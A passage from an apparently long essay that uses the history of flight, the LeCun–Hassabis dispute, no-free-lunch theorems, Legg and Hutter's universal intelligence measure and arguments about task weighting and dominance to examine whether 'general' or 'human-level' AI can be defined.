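It is also misleading to say that aircraft flew before anyone understood lift, if this suggests that the Wrights guessed. When they began in 1899, they wrote to the Smithsonian Institution for technical papers and learned the standard equation for lift, which NASA gives as

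L = k × V² × A × c

Here L is the lift in pounds, V is the speed of the air in miles per hour and A is the area of the wing in square feet. The air-pressure coefficient, k, is the force in pounds on a flat plate one foot square that meets the air face-on at one mile per hour. The lift coefficient, c, is the wing's lift as a fraction of the force on a flat plate of the same area. It depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the wind.

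The Wrights used 0.005 for k, as the German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal had. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, the English engineer John Smeaton had arrived at this figure in the eighteenth century for designing windmills. Other published values went as low as 0.0027. Suppose a wing of 200 square feet has a lift coefficient of 0.25 and meets a wind of 20 miles per hour. With k at 0.005, the equation predicts 0.005 × 400 × 200 × 0.25, or 100 pounds of lift. With k at 0.0033, which the Wrights later adopted and which is close to the modern value of 0.00326, it predicts 66 pounds. To get 100 pounds, a builder would have to enlarge the wing to about 303 square feet or wait for a wind of nearly 25 miles per hour.

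The Wrights discovered the error by flying. They designed their 1901 glider to lift 250 pounds, including a pilot, when flown as a kite in a 15-mile-per-hour wind. It could barely lift its own 100 pounds, and only at a much steeper angle to the wind than they had planned. NASA reports that, by the Wrights' own measurements, the glider produced a third of the lift they had predicted, or about 83 pounds. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Wright Story* says Wilbur Wright used data from the 1901 flights to calculate his own value for k. Correcting k lowers the prediction only to 165 pounds, which is still about twice the measured lift. The lift coefficient they had taken from Lilienthal's tables must therefore have been about twice the true figure for their wing.

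To check the tables, the brothers first mounted a model wing and a flat plate on a bicycle wheel, attached the wheel to the handlebars of a bicycle, and rode through Dayton, Ohio. They set the wing at the angle where, according to Lilienthal's figures, its lift would balance the drag of the plate. The wheel turned, so something was wrong, but the test was too crude to measure the error. In the autumn of 1901 they built a wind tunnel, a box with a fan that blew air over models made from strips of steel. They made between 100 and 200 models and studied about 30 in detail, changing one feature at a time.

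They also built two balances, one for lift and one for drag. The lift balance compared the lift of a model with the drag of a flat plate in the same wind. If the lift was half the drag on a plate of equal area, c was 0.5, whatever the value of k. The brothers could therefore test Lilienthal's lift coefficients without relying on k, which they also distrusted.

Lilienthal's figures were right for his own wings, which were fairly short with a rounded outline, but wrong for the Wrights' long, thin, rectangular wings. The brothers used their own data to design a successful glider in 1902 and the propellers of the powered airplane they flew in 1903. The Wright Brothers Aeroplane Company credits them as the first to check laboratory results against the performance of an aircraft in flight.

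The Wrights lacked a full theory of lift, but they had an equation for it, could measure each quantity in the equation, and could find their errors by flying. Lilienthal's tables misled them when they applied the tables to a new kind of wing, much as an evaluator can be misled by assuming that a good score will carry over to a new kind of task.

### Flying while experts disagreed

None of these measurements explained why a wing lifts. The coefficient c recorded how much lift a shape produced, and experts still disagreed about the explanation long after 1903. Mathematicians could describe an ideal fluid, which has no friction, but their standard account of its flow past a wing predicted no lift or drag. *The Enigma of the Aerofoil* (2011), by the sociologist of science David Bloor, describes how British and German experts tried to solve this problem.

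In Germany, Wilhelm Kutta and Ludwig Prandtl treated the flow as a straight stream combined with a current circling the wing. The two move in the same direction above the wing, which speeds up the air, and in opposite directions below it, which slows the air down. Slower air has higher pressure, so the air below pushes the wing up. In modern notation, the lift on each metre of wing is ρVΓ, where ρ is the air's density, V is its speed and Γ is the strength of the circulation. With a density of 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre, a speed of 30 metres per second and a circulation of 10 square metres per second, each metre of wing produces 360 newtons of lift, enough to support about 37 kilograms.

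British experts objected that nothing in the theory of an ideal fluid could start the circulation. They preferred a model based on the physicist Lord Rayleigh's work, in which the air breaks away from both edges of the wing and leaves a wake between them. *Rival Theories of Aerofoil, 1904–26*, Bloor's summary of his research for the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, reports that the British knew of the German theory but found it unattractive, and accepted it only around 1926. By the First World War, the airplane was an established technology. Manufacturers built tens of thousands without worrying about why wings worked, as the magazine Flying notes in its review of Bloor's book.

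In 1925 the British theorist Richard Southwell told the Royal Aeronautical Society that "we have next to no idea" why an aerofoil lifts. He wanted an explanation derived from the equations for a fluid with friction, which nobody could solve for a wing. By then Prandtl had found simple formulas that worked at the small angles pilots normally use, and engineers still rely on them. Whether people in 1925 understood lift depends on whether understanding means predicting it well enough to design a wing or deriving it from basic physics. Many people who fly still believe a mistaken explanation of lift. In *The Enigma of the Aerofoil*, another review of Bloor's book, Fred Starr rejects the usual story that air speeds up over a wing simply because the top is curved.

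Defenders of AGI are right that people built aircraft, and everyone could see that they flew, while experts disagreed about why. But theory was still useful. The Wrights used as much of it as they could get, and Prandtl's formulas helped later engineers predict how new designs would perform.

### How closely intelligence resembles flight

Critics can accept all this and still deny that intelligence is like flight. Everyone can agree that a machine has flown if it takes off under its own power, carries a person for a mile and lands safely. Banerjee (2025), in *When Planes Fly Better than Birds*, is sympathetic to the comparison but warns that it may mislead, because intelligence depends more than flight does on goals, values and contexts. For example, a reply that would win an argument may be a poor one if the speaker's goal is to keep a friend.

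Flight is harder to define than this contrast suggests. In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), the psychologist Robert French imagines an island where seagulls are the only flying animals. Two philosophers there try to define flying. They reject moving through the air, because a thrown pebble does that, and staying up, because clouds and balloons do. They also reject having wings and feathers, because penguins have both. The philosophers give up and adopt the Seagull Test, which a machine passes if nobody watching on radar can tell it from a seagull. Helicopters, jets, bats and even albatrosses would fail.

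French was arguing that Turing's test is really a test of human intelligence. His story also shows why aircraft builders didn't need a definition of flight. They agreed on particular achievements they wanted, so they didn't have to settle whether a balloon or a kite really flies. Intelligence has such achievements too, like winning a chess game or proving a theorem, so the critics' objection fails for single tasks. The objection is much stronger against the general term, because most definitions of AGI require someone to decide which of many achievements count, and how much, whereas people could agree that the Wrights had flown without making that kind of decision.

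A second difference concerns what flyers have in common. To stay level, a gull and an airliner must each produce lift equal to its weight, and the same laws govern both. This shared requirement makes a single science of birds and aircraft possible. Hayes and Ford expected computation to make a single science of minds possible in the same way. Ford (2019) returned to the idea in a talk summary, suggesting that "perhaps computation itself is the air that provides lift for the wings of thought". Science News' *Mind-Expanding Machines* had earlier called Ford's position controversial among AI researchers.

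Ford is right to say "perhaps", because people and machines may both compute without computation being much like lift. An engineer who knows a wing's lift coefficient can calculate how much weight it can carry at a new speed. Nobody has an equally dependable equation for predicting how well an AI system will do at an unfamiliar task from a few measurements of it. The history of aviation can't show whether such an equation exists.

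### Flying as well as a bird

In 1995, when aircraft could already fly miles above the clouds at three times the speed of sound, Hayes and Ford doubted that any airplane would ever land on a tree branch or scoop a swimming fish from the sea. Engineers have since built small flying robots that can perch on branches, but these carry no passengers, and an airliner still needs a runway. Whether aircraft fly as well as birds depends on how much the person asking values speed, load and the ability to land in trees. No history of aviation gives a year in which aircraft reached bird level, and engineers have not needed one to develop aircraft.

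Hayes took the same view of human level in an interview series that Alexander Kruel published between 2011 and 2013 (Gyrodiot, 2020, *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*). He said that AI systems had been superhuman in some ways for many years and were subhuman, or rather non-human, in others. He did not think intelligence could be measured on a single scale, the way sea level can. He expected a self-driving car to drive far better than any person because its attention would not lapse and it would react faster, but he did not think this would make it an artificial human. He also saw no reason to build artificial people at great expense when there were already plenty of real people.

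Anyone who uses this analogy to defend a human-level threshold is therefore defending something Hayes rejected. An argument can prove more than its author intended, but this one does not support such a threshold, because aviation never had one of this kind. The analogy supports the claim that a machine plays chess better than any person, but not any particular choice of tasks and comparison group, such as the one Hendrycks and colleagues make.

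Two satires apply the arguments of AI sceptics to flight. *Artificial Flight and Other Myths* (2010), published by the webcomic Dresden Codak, is written as an essay by a bird named Roger Puffin. Puffin admits that no two bird scientists agree on what flight is, but he is sure that true flight requires feathers and flapping wings, so bats and insects do not count. To pass the Tern Test, an artificial flier must convince an average bird that it is a bird. Puffin worries that even a machine that passed might only appear to fly, because the essence of flight could be hidden in the cells.

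The satire is effective against any definition of intelligence that requires human methods for no good reason. It is less effective against Tim Maudlin, who argued that producing the right outputs is not enough for intelligence. A machine that appears to fly from London to New York, and arrives with its passengers, has flown. The satire depends on intelligence being like flight in this respect, which Maudlin denies.

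The other satire, written in 2022 with some help from the language model GPT-3, calls birds the only known "general flight" machines. Its narrator points out that no plane can throw a goat off a cliff, as an eagle can, or push a rival's eggs out of a nest, as a cuckoo chick can. The narrator concludes that planes will take few jobs from birds, and can't see how they could change war or travel. The joke is that planes changed both while still lacking most of a bird's abilities. This is a good answer to people who dismiss AI because it fails at things any child can do, but it does not show that AI is general. Planes transformed the world without ever becoming general flyers by the narrator's standard.

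### Using flight to predict the future of AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, has warned against arguing that one thing will do what another does because the two are alike. He gives the example of an alchemist who covers lead with lemon glaze because gold is yellow, and ends up with yellow lead. Builders of flapping machines reasoned in much the same way. Yudkowsky argues that people also reason this way when they count the signals passing between brain cells each second, buy a computer that performs as many operations, and expect intelligence to emerge. The Wrights could explain to someone who had never seen a bird what flying was and why their machine would do it. Yudkowsky doubts that the computer's owner could explain "human-equivalent intelligence" without pointing to a human.

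His warning also applies to the analogy with flight. Aircraft succeeded before experts agreed about lift, but this is a reason to expect the same of AI only if AI shares whatever made that success possible. Yudkowsky stresses that the Wrights calculated, before their airplane flew, that it would fly. But their 1901 calculations of lift were wrong by a factor of three, and the later ones were trustworthy because of the measurements they made in between.

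The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *An Analogy For The State Of AI* (2020), used flight to argue for the opposite forecast. He compared AI research from 1956 onwards to balloons, kites and gliders. Around 2010, deep learning (the training of large neural networks) supplied the equivalent of an engine light enough for powered flight. Brooks expected deep learning to change the world as airplanes had. But he compared human-level intelligence to the Moon, which no improved airplane will ever reach. Getting there would take the equivalent of rockets, and nobody knew how hard those would be to build. If the Earth had twice its diameter and the same density, surface gravity would be twice as strong, and chemical rockets might not be able to put people into orbit.

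Brooks says that he began with his beliefs and then found an analogy to fit them, so the analogy is not evidence for them. Airplanes can't reach the Moon because wings need air and there is none on the way, but Brooks does not identify anything that deep learning needs and will run out of. Systems based on deep learning have since helped to solve problems that had defeated mathematicians for more than a century, so they have gone further than a comparison with the airplanes of 1910 would suggest. His analogy also assumes that human-level intelligence is a single destination. One reader objected in a comment on the essay that, unlike the empty space before the Moon, there are many interesting and useful machines between current AI and human-level AI.

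### What the analogy establishes

The comparison is weak support for any forecast, but it is a counterexample to the rule that nobody can build something, or recognise that it works, without an agreed theory of it. People built working aircraft for more than twenty years without an agreed theory of flight, and they also measured temperature before they could explain it. Critics who say that AGI needs an agreed theory of intelligence must therefore explain what makes intelligence different from flight.

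The aircraft counterexample applies only where people can say what they want a machine to do and measure whether it does it, as the Wrights could. Chess and formal proofs meet this condition, so people can recognise superhuman capability in them while still disagreeing about the nature of intelligence. All wings produce lift, but the analogy does not show that abilities at different tasks have anything similar in common, so it leaves open whether a machine can be generally intelligent. It also does not define "human level".

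## Whether any intelligence is general

People who call an intelligence general usually mean that it can cope with tasks nobody prepared it for. A machine could be superhuman at a thousand tasks and still lack this ability, if engineers gave it a separate skill for each one. Human beings are the standard example of general intelligence, but some AI researchers doubt that even humans are general.

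### The dispute between LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and seems general only to humans. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his main example, chess. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so looking two moves ahead for each player means considering about 30⁴, or 810,000, sequences. The brain lacks the memory for such a search, so people are terrible at chess compared with machines, although robots still cannot do what any cat can. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes an earlier talk in Paris in which he called AGI "kind of a misnomer" for the same reason.

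Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he considered the brain general "in the Turing Machine sense", meaning that its architecture could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. A Turing machine is Alan Turing's mathematical model of a computer, and Hassabis regards both brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines. On the chess example, he accepted that Magnus Carlsen may not play perfectly, but found it amazing that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all, and airliners too.

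The appeal to Turing machines is the weaker part of this reply. A person with enough paper and patience can carry out any program by hand, but a phone with enough memory can also run any program, and nobody calls the phone generally intelligent. Learning is harder than following a program because the learner has to find the right one. With unlimited time, a learner could do this by trying every program in turn, but at a billion a second, trying all the programs that are 100 bits long would take about 40 trillion years. A definition that ignores time therefore counts learners as general even if they are far too slow to be useful. The invention of chess and airliners is better evidence, because people managed it with the time and memory they had.

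LeCun's example has a weakness too. Losing to a machine at chess shows that people play below the highest possible level, whereas generality is about how many different things they can do. Someone who speaks 20 languages badly is still more of a generalist than someone who speaks one perfectly.

### A proposal to give up on generality

Two months later LeCun and three co-authors developed his argument into a case against AGI as a goal. Their paper, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), discusses two reasons for calling people general. The first is that an average educated person can do many kinds of thing, such as planning, moving about and thinking abstractly. The second is that people can learn to specialise in anything from plumbing to advanced mathematics. The paper calls both reasons circular, because they define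 generality by what people can do and then present people as the model of it. Evolution equipped people for survival, which is why walking feels easier to them than chess, although computers mastered chess first. Some animals navigate by echoes, which people cannot do at a high level.

Goldfeder and colleagues argue, against Hassabis, that a brain with finite memory, time and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Arithmetic supports them. Ten yes-or-no facts can combine in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules for answering yes or no to each combination, a number with 309 digits. With 300 facts, there are more combinations than atoms in the observable universe, and most rules have no description much shorter than the full list of answers. But the same limit applies to every computer that anyone could build. If generality means handling most possible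 problems, nothing is general, and we can't use the term to distinguish a person from a pocket calculator.

Goldfeder and colleagues require a definition of AI's goal to meet three criteria: the goal must be feasible, at least in theory; the definition must be consistent, so that anything that qualifies as general really is general; and there must be a clear measure of progress. They find that none of the main definitions of AGI meets all three.

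| Definition | Verdict | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues: match or exceed a well-educated adult | Inconsistent | Human cognition is not general |
| Hassabis: do almost any cognitive task that people can | Inconsistent | It leaves out physical tasks and anything people cannot do |
| Chollet: acquire skills efficiently | Inconsistent | Chollet himself says human intelligence is general only in a limited sense |
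| *Levels of AGI*: perform a wide range of tasks at human level or above | Infeasible | Finite resources cannot support such broad performance |
| Legg and Hutter: achieve goals in a wide range of environments | Infeasible | The range includes every computable environment |
| OpenAI: outperform people at most economically valuable work | Not assessable | The list of tasks keeps growing |

The verdicts of inconsistency assume that "general" means "without limits", which it rarely does in ordinary English. A general hospital does not treat every disease, and a general store does not sell everything, but neither name is a contradiction. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the complaint that they are arguing about a word, and answer that the wording of a field's goal matters because researchers who believe that people are general may aim only to imitate people. That may be a good reason to choose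 another goal, but it does not make Chollet's definition inconsistent. The verdicts of infeasibility are also doubtful, because Legg and Hutter proposed a scale, and a scale can be useful even if nothing reaches the top.

The paper proposes replacing the concept of AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which is "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do". It must also be able to adapt to useful tasks that people cannot do. The proposed measure of progress is how quickly a system learns new skills.

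This definition is consistent because it does not claim generality, but it does less well on the other two criteria. Read literally, it is infeasible, because many adults already play noughts and crosses perfectly and no machine can exceed them. Changing "exceed" to "match or exceed" would fix this. The difficulty with assessment is more serious. Goldfeder and colleagues object that OpenAI's list of tasks keeps growing, but their own list includes everything people can do and useful tasks beyond that. They admit that they have not defined "utility" and leave that to others.

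Measuring how fast a system learns also requires choosing tasks and deciding how much each one counts. Suppose one system learns to translate in two hours and to drive in ten, while another needs five hours for each. If the tasks count equally, the second system is faster, with an average of five hours against six. But if translation counts for three-quarters of the total, the first system is faster because its average falls to four hours.

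The paper's case for specialists rests partly on limited resources. A system that spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. Goldfeder and colleagues therefore hold that the AI that folds proteins should not be the AI that folds laundry, and they point to AlphaFold, which greatly improved the prediction of protein structures by concentrating on that problem. This argument would be decisive if each task had to be learned separately. However, they acknowledge that training on several tasks can help when the tasks have something in common and harm when they compete. Experiments have to determine which happens. GPT-6 Astra, for example, was not made only for theoretical physics, but it solved 49 of the 50 physics problems set by Chandra and colleagues.

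Goldfeder and colleagues also count a large model as specialised if it sends different questions to different parts of itself. That description may be useful to an engineer, but a system that people can use for both physics and translation is broadly capable, however it divides the work internally.

### People's reach beyond their ancestors' lives

Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares defend the idea of general intelligence, without claiming that it has no limits, in *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, written for the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles an hour and a sperm whale can dive miles below the sea, but neither could do what the other does. People have gone faster than the falcon and deeper than the whale in machines they designed, although their ancestors rarely faced an engineering problem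 harder than making a spear. They argue that natural selection cannot have given people instincts for submarines or Moon rockets, so these achievements must come from an ability to learn about things that people are not born understanding.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this ability with two people who move to a new town. Alice memorises the way to each shop she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on the routes she knows, but Beth can go anywhere, avoid traffic at rush hour, and perhaps even design the streets of another town. Yudkowsky and Soares think that some learning resembles Beth's, and that a mind is more general if it does more of this kind of learning.

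On this account, generality comes in degrees. Deep Blue could not even play draughts. The algorithms behind AlphaGo were more general, since a variant of them set new records in chess and played Atari video games well. But DeepMind trained a separate program for each game, so the learning method was broad while each program was narrow. Someone who calls an AI system general should therefore say whether they mean the learning method or the trained program.

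Yudkowsky and Soares agree with LeCun that people cannot match the best chess programs unaided, but they disagree with him about what counts as a human achievement. They credit people with diving deeper than whales because people built submarines, and by the same reasoning people play superb chess because they built the programs. LeCun judges the brain without its tools. Both ways of counting are legitimate, but an employer or a government that wants to know what people can get done needs the one that includes tools.

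One objection is that no individual could build a submarine alone. Submarines took many generations of people teaching one another, so they may be evidence about human societies more than about single minds. That weakens any direct comparison between one AI system and humanity's record. The contrast with other animals remains, because whales also live in groups and learn from one another but have not built aircraft. Goldfeder and colleagues could also reply that people notice what they have managed to do and overlook what they never could. This is true, and it rules out calling people universal, but people have still done engineering for which they had no instinct.

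Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a mature theory of generality. They would like to say that a more general mind can predict and steer events in a wider range of environments, but they cannot say how to count environments or measure their difficulty. Their evidence shows that people are much more general than whales, but not by how much, and it does not help us compare a person with a machine that is better at physics and worse at reading pictures.

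### The no-free-lunch theorem

LeCun's side and Hassabis both appeal to "no free lunch" theorems, which the computer scientist David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s. Hassabis cites them when he concedes that finite systems must specialise, and Goldfeder and colleagues use them to reject any goal that covers everything computable. Majumdar uses them to argue against the idea of a system that can learn any task from data.

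An example with three mushrooms illustrates the main idea. Each mushroom, A, B and C, is either edible (E) or poisonous (P), so there are 2 × 2 × 2, or 8, possible worlds. A learner finds out whether A and B are edible, then must guess whether C is. The table compares a learner who always guesses that C is like A with one who always guesses the opposite.

| World (A, B, C) | Guess: C is like A | Guess: C is unlike A |
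|---|---|---|
| E, E, E | right | wrong |
| E, E, P | wrong | right |
| E, P, E | right | wrong |
| E, P, P | wrong | right |
| P, E, E | wrong | right |
| P, E, P | right | wrong |
| P, P, E | wrong | right |
| P, P, P | right | wrong |

Every learner, however clever, is right about C in 4 of the 8 worlds. Once the learner knows about A and B, two worlds remain that differ only in C, so any guess is right in one and wrong in the other. Wolpert proved more generally that every learner gets 50 per cent of the unseen cases right, averaged over all possible ways of sorting things into two classes.

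This result depends on giving every world equal weight in the average. Suppose instead that mushrooms in the same wood tend to be alike, so that the worlds EEE and PPP each have a probability of 1/4 and the other six have 1/12 each. The learner who guesses that C is like A is then right with a probability of 1/4 + 1/12 + 1/12 + 1/4, or two-thirds, and the contrary learner is right with a probability of one-third.

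Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem*, argue that the real world is uneven in a similar way. They use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, while a string of random digits usually has no description much shorter than itself. Fewer than one in 500,000 of all strings of a given length can be shortened by 20 bits or more. Giving every possible dataset equal weight therefore gives almost all the weight to noise, from which nobody can learn anything.

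Real data, however, contain patterns. Goldblum and colleagues compressed the labels in a range of real datasets to well below their original size, which would be practically impossible if the labels were random. They also rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images and gave them to neural networks designed for pictures. The networks learned to make useful predictions, although the tables had none of the spatial structure of a photograph. Even untrained language models with random settings assigned higher probabilities to simple sequences of numbers than to complicated ones. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that one flexible learner with a preference for simple explanations can do well on many unrelated problems.

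Their datasets are not a fair sample of all problems, since researchers seldom collect noise, but neither are the problems that people want AI to solve. The experiments show that the theorem is no reason to expect a single learner to fall short of the best specialist at each task, though they do not show that it will do as well. Under a related theorem, every learner does badly on some problem that another learner solves perfectly. This rules out a mind that is best at everything, but Hassabis claimed less than that for the brain.

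### The formula for universal intelligence

The theorem leaves a practical question: if all possible problems should not count equally, how much should each one count? Legg and Hutter's formal measure gives an exact answer. There are infinitely many environments that a computer could simulate, so they could not all have the same positive weight without the total becoming infinite. *Universal Intelligence* gives more weight to simpler ones:

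Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent, which can be a person, an animal or a program. An environment, μ, responds to each of the agent's actions with an observation and a reward. E is the set of all environments that a computer can simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The environment's weight, 2^(−K(μ)), halves with every extra bit, from 1/8 at 3 bits to 1/1,024 at 10 bits. The agent's universal intelligence, Υ, is the weighted sum of its expected rewards across all the environments in E.

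One of the environments in the paper is a playground slide. An agent that rests at the bottom in the first turn gets a reward of 1/32. An agent that climbs gets nothing in the first turn, but slides down in the second and gets 1/4. Resting for both turns earns only 3/64, so an agent that looks one step further ahead gets a higher V. Deep Blue scores lower under the formula than a crude program that records which actions have earned rewards. Deep Blue is superb at chess, but chess is one fairly complex environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue would miss even the simplest patterns in other environments.

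Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k is 1, 2, 3 and 4, but it gives 58 next. On an intelligence test, 58 is wrong because the rule behind it is needlessly complicated. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight, which rewards agents that also prefer the simpler rule.

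Not everyone accepts this step. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, while an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. A computer uses about 100 bits to store 12 letters of plain text. Unless the programming language had special commands for them, a human job or a foreign language would need a far longer description and would count for almost nothing. Occam's razor may be a good guide to which explanation is true without implying that success matters most in the simplest environments.

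Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in every case. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) warn that turning the definition into a practical test is not straightforward. Legg and Hutter did not know how well a person would score, but they suspected that people might not do much better than some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for processing sensory information. The broadest formal measure of intelligence therefore supports part of LeCun's view.

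### How changing the computer changes the ranking

The length of the shortest program depends on the computer that runs it, or in practice on the programming language. Legg and Hutter call the chosen computer the reference machine. A language with a built-in command for drawing mazes can describe a maze in very few bits, while another language may need many more. Switching machines changes a complexity by no more than the length of a program that translates between them. That difference matters little for very long strings, but a difference of two bits changes a weight by a factor of four, which is enough to reverse a ranking.

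Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a card game. On machine 1 the maze takes 3 bits to describe and the card game takes 5, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. On machine 2 the lengths are reversed. One agent is good at mazes and the other at cards.

| | Reward in the maze | Reward in the card game | Score on machine 1 | Score on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze agent | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.106 | 0.050 |
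| Card agent | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.050 | 0.106 |

On machine 1 the maze agent scores 0.8/8 + 0.2/32, or about 0.106, and is twice as intelligent as the card agent. On machine 2 it is half as intelligent as the card agent, although neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change in this way but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple reference machines. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, however, Jan Leike and Hutter (2015) prove that the right choice of machine can bring the score of any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, arbitrarily close to the maximum. They choose a machine that gives enormous weight to one environment, which treats the agent normally while it follows a fixed pattern of behaviour but never rewards it again once it departs from the pattern. If the pattern is to do nothing, an agent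 that does nothing scores close to the maximum. A similar choice can give AIXI, the theoretical agent that Hutter designed to get the highest possible score, a score close to the minimum.

Leike and Hutter call such machines unnatural. A defender of the formula could exclude them, but it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. Markus Müller tried to identify the natural machines by how short a program they need to imitate one another, but the calculation has no solution. Another idea is to allow only machines that a standard computer can imitate with a short program, though somebody then has to choose the standard computer. The measure is still exact once people agree on a machine, but they have to decide what should count, and avoiding that decision was one of the measure's attractions.

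### Majumdar's theorems

Majumdar extends this dependence on weights to every concept of AGI. He defines AGI by nine conditions, including breadth, quick adaptation and the ability to transfer what a system learns from one task to another. All nine depend on which tasks are listed and how often each comes up. He proves several theorems and concludes from them that AGI does not exist independently of these choices, and that forecasts of its arrival are "category errors".

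Majumdar's central theorem is correct but establishes little. It takes a system that is better at one task than at another, which passes if all the weight is on the first task and fails if all the weight is on the second. But a test with only one task doesn't test generality. To challenge a defender of AGI, Majumdar would have to show that sensible weightings, each covering many tasks, give opposite verdicts on the same system. They sometimes do, but the proof does not establish how often.

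By another theorem, if someone can choose any weights for a fixed list of tasks, the lowest average they can produce equals the system's score on its weakest task. Majumdar concludes that no system can count as AGI under every weighting. This does not follow, because if the pass mark is 70, a system whose weakest score is 75 passes under any weighting. Majumdar dismisses worst-case standards because anyone can defeat them by adding one impossible task to the list. That objection applies to open-ended lists but not to a list fixed in advance.

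Two other results have flaws. Majumdar tries to prove that no system can be robust against every kind of change to its tasks, but the proof works only if the standard for robustness allows no failures. If rewording the questions makes 1 per cent of a system's answers wrong and the standard allows 5 per cent, the system meets the standard, contrary to the theorem.

Under his theorem about transfer, the average gap between a system's scores on practice tasks and on new tasks is at most √(2I/n), where n is the number of practice tasks and I measures how much the trained system depends on which practice tasks were used. With I at 2 and n at 400, the gap is at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. A small I therefore makes practice scores a better guide to new tasks, but Majumdar concludes that it makes them unreliable.

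Nor are forecasts of AGI category errors, as long as they state the tasks and the weights.

### Weights and dominance

A hypothetical example shows when the choice of weights matters. Suppose a person scores 70 on each of three tasks. One AI system scores far above the person on one task and below on the other two, while a second system scores higher than the person on all three.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average with equal weights | Average if task 1 counts half |
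|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Uneven system | 95 | 40 | 60 | 65 | 72.5 |
| System better at everything | 95 | 80 | 75 | 83.3 | 86.25 |

With equal weights, the uneven system scores 65 and the person scores 70. If task 1 counts for half of the total and the other two for a quarter each, the system scores 72.5 and the person still scores 70. They tie when task 1 counts for four-ninths of the total. Further testing cannot settle which is more capable overall, because people can agree on all six scores and still disagree about how much each task should count.

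The other system leads the person by 25, 10 and 5 points. Any weighted average of three positive numbers is positive, so the system scores higher than the person under every possible weighting. This is called dominance, which means being at least as good at every task and better at some. OpenAI might give most of the weight to paid work and a teacher might give it to learning, but both would have to rank this system above the person.

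Checking for dominance also requires only the order of the scores on each test. An evaluator has to know who did better at chess and who did better at physics, but doesn't have to decide how many points in a chess rating are worth one mark in a physics exam, as calculating an average would require.

"Human level" usually means parity with people, which is much harder to define. A system with different strengths from a person matches that person overall only under particular weights, such as the four-ninths in the example. Slightly more weight on task 1 makes the system superhuman overall, and slightly less makes it subhuman. It would match the person under every weighting only if it scored exactly 70 on every task, and nobody expects a machine to have the same profile as a human being. In this respect, superintelligence has a clearer definition than human-level AI, although it sounds more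 speculative.

Anyone claiming dominance must still specify which people the system dominates. Suppose a physicist scores 90, 50 and 40 on three tasks and a pianist scores 40, 50 and 90. A system that scores 80 on each task has a much higher average than either person but dominates neither. To dominate both, it would need at least 90, 50 and 90. A system that dominates the average adult may therefore be far from dominating every expert in their own field.

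The list of tasks must also be limited. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments. Whenever two agents behave differently at some point, one environment forever rewards the first agent's choice and punishes the second's, and another does the reverse. A brilliant agent therefore cannot dominate a foolish one unless people first exclude environments that reward foolishness for no reason. Comparing agents by dominance avoids the dispute over how to weight tasks, but people still have to decide which tasks to include.

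The standard is also demanding, since a single weakness breaks it. Definitions of superintelligence usually allow for exceptions by requiring the system to exceed people in "virtually all" domains. Allowing exceptions means the tasks must be weighted again, but the choice of weights may matter little. Suppose a system leads people by 10 points at every task except one, where it trails by 30. Its weighted average is still higher than theirs as long as that task counts for less than a quarter of the total. With a hundred tasks, few people would give any one of them that much weight, unless it was something like not causing serious harm.

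## Whether abilities go together in AI systems

The choice of weights matters less if the systems that do best at mathematics also do best at law, programming and everything else. Almost any weights will then rank the systems in the same order, and an overall score will summarise something real about them. If the abilities vary independently, the overall score is only a convention. Researchers can check by giving AI systems the same set of tests and extracting a general factor from the scores, as psychologists extract g from people's scores. AI systems' scores show a similar pattern, although Pinker thought g irrelevant to AI because it exists only as a pattern in human scores.

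### A general factor in AI scores

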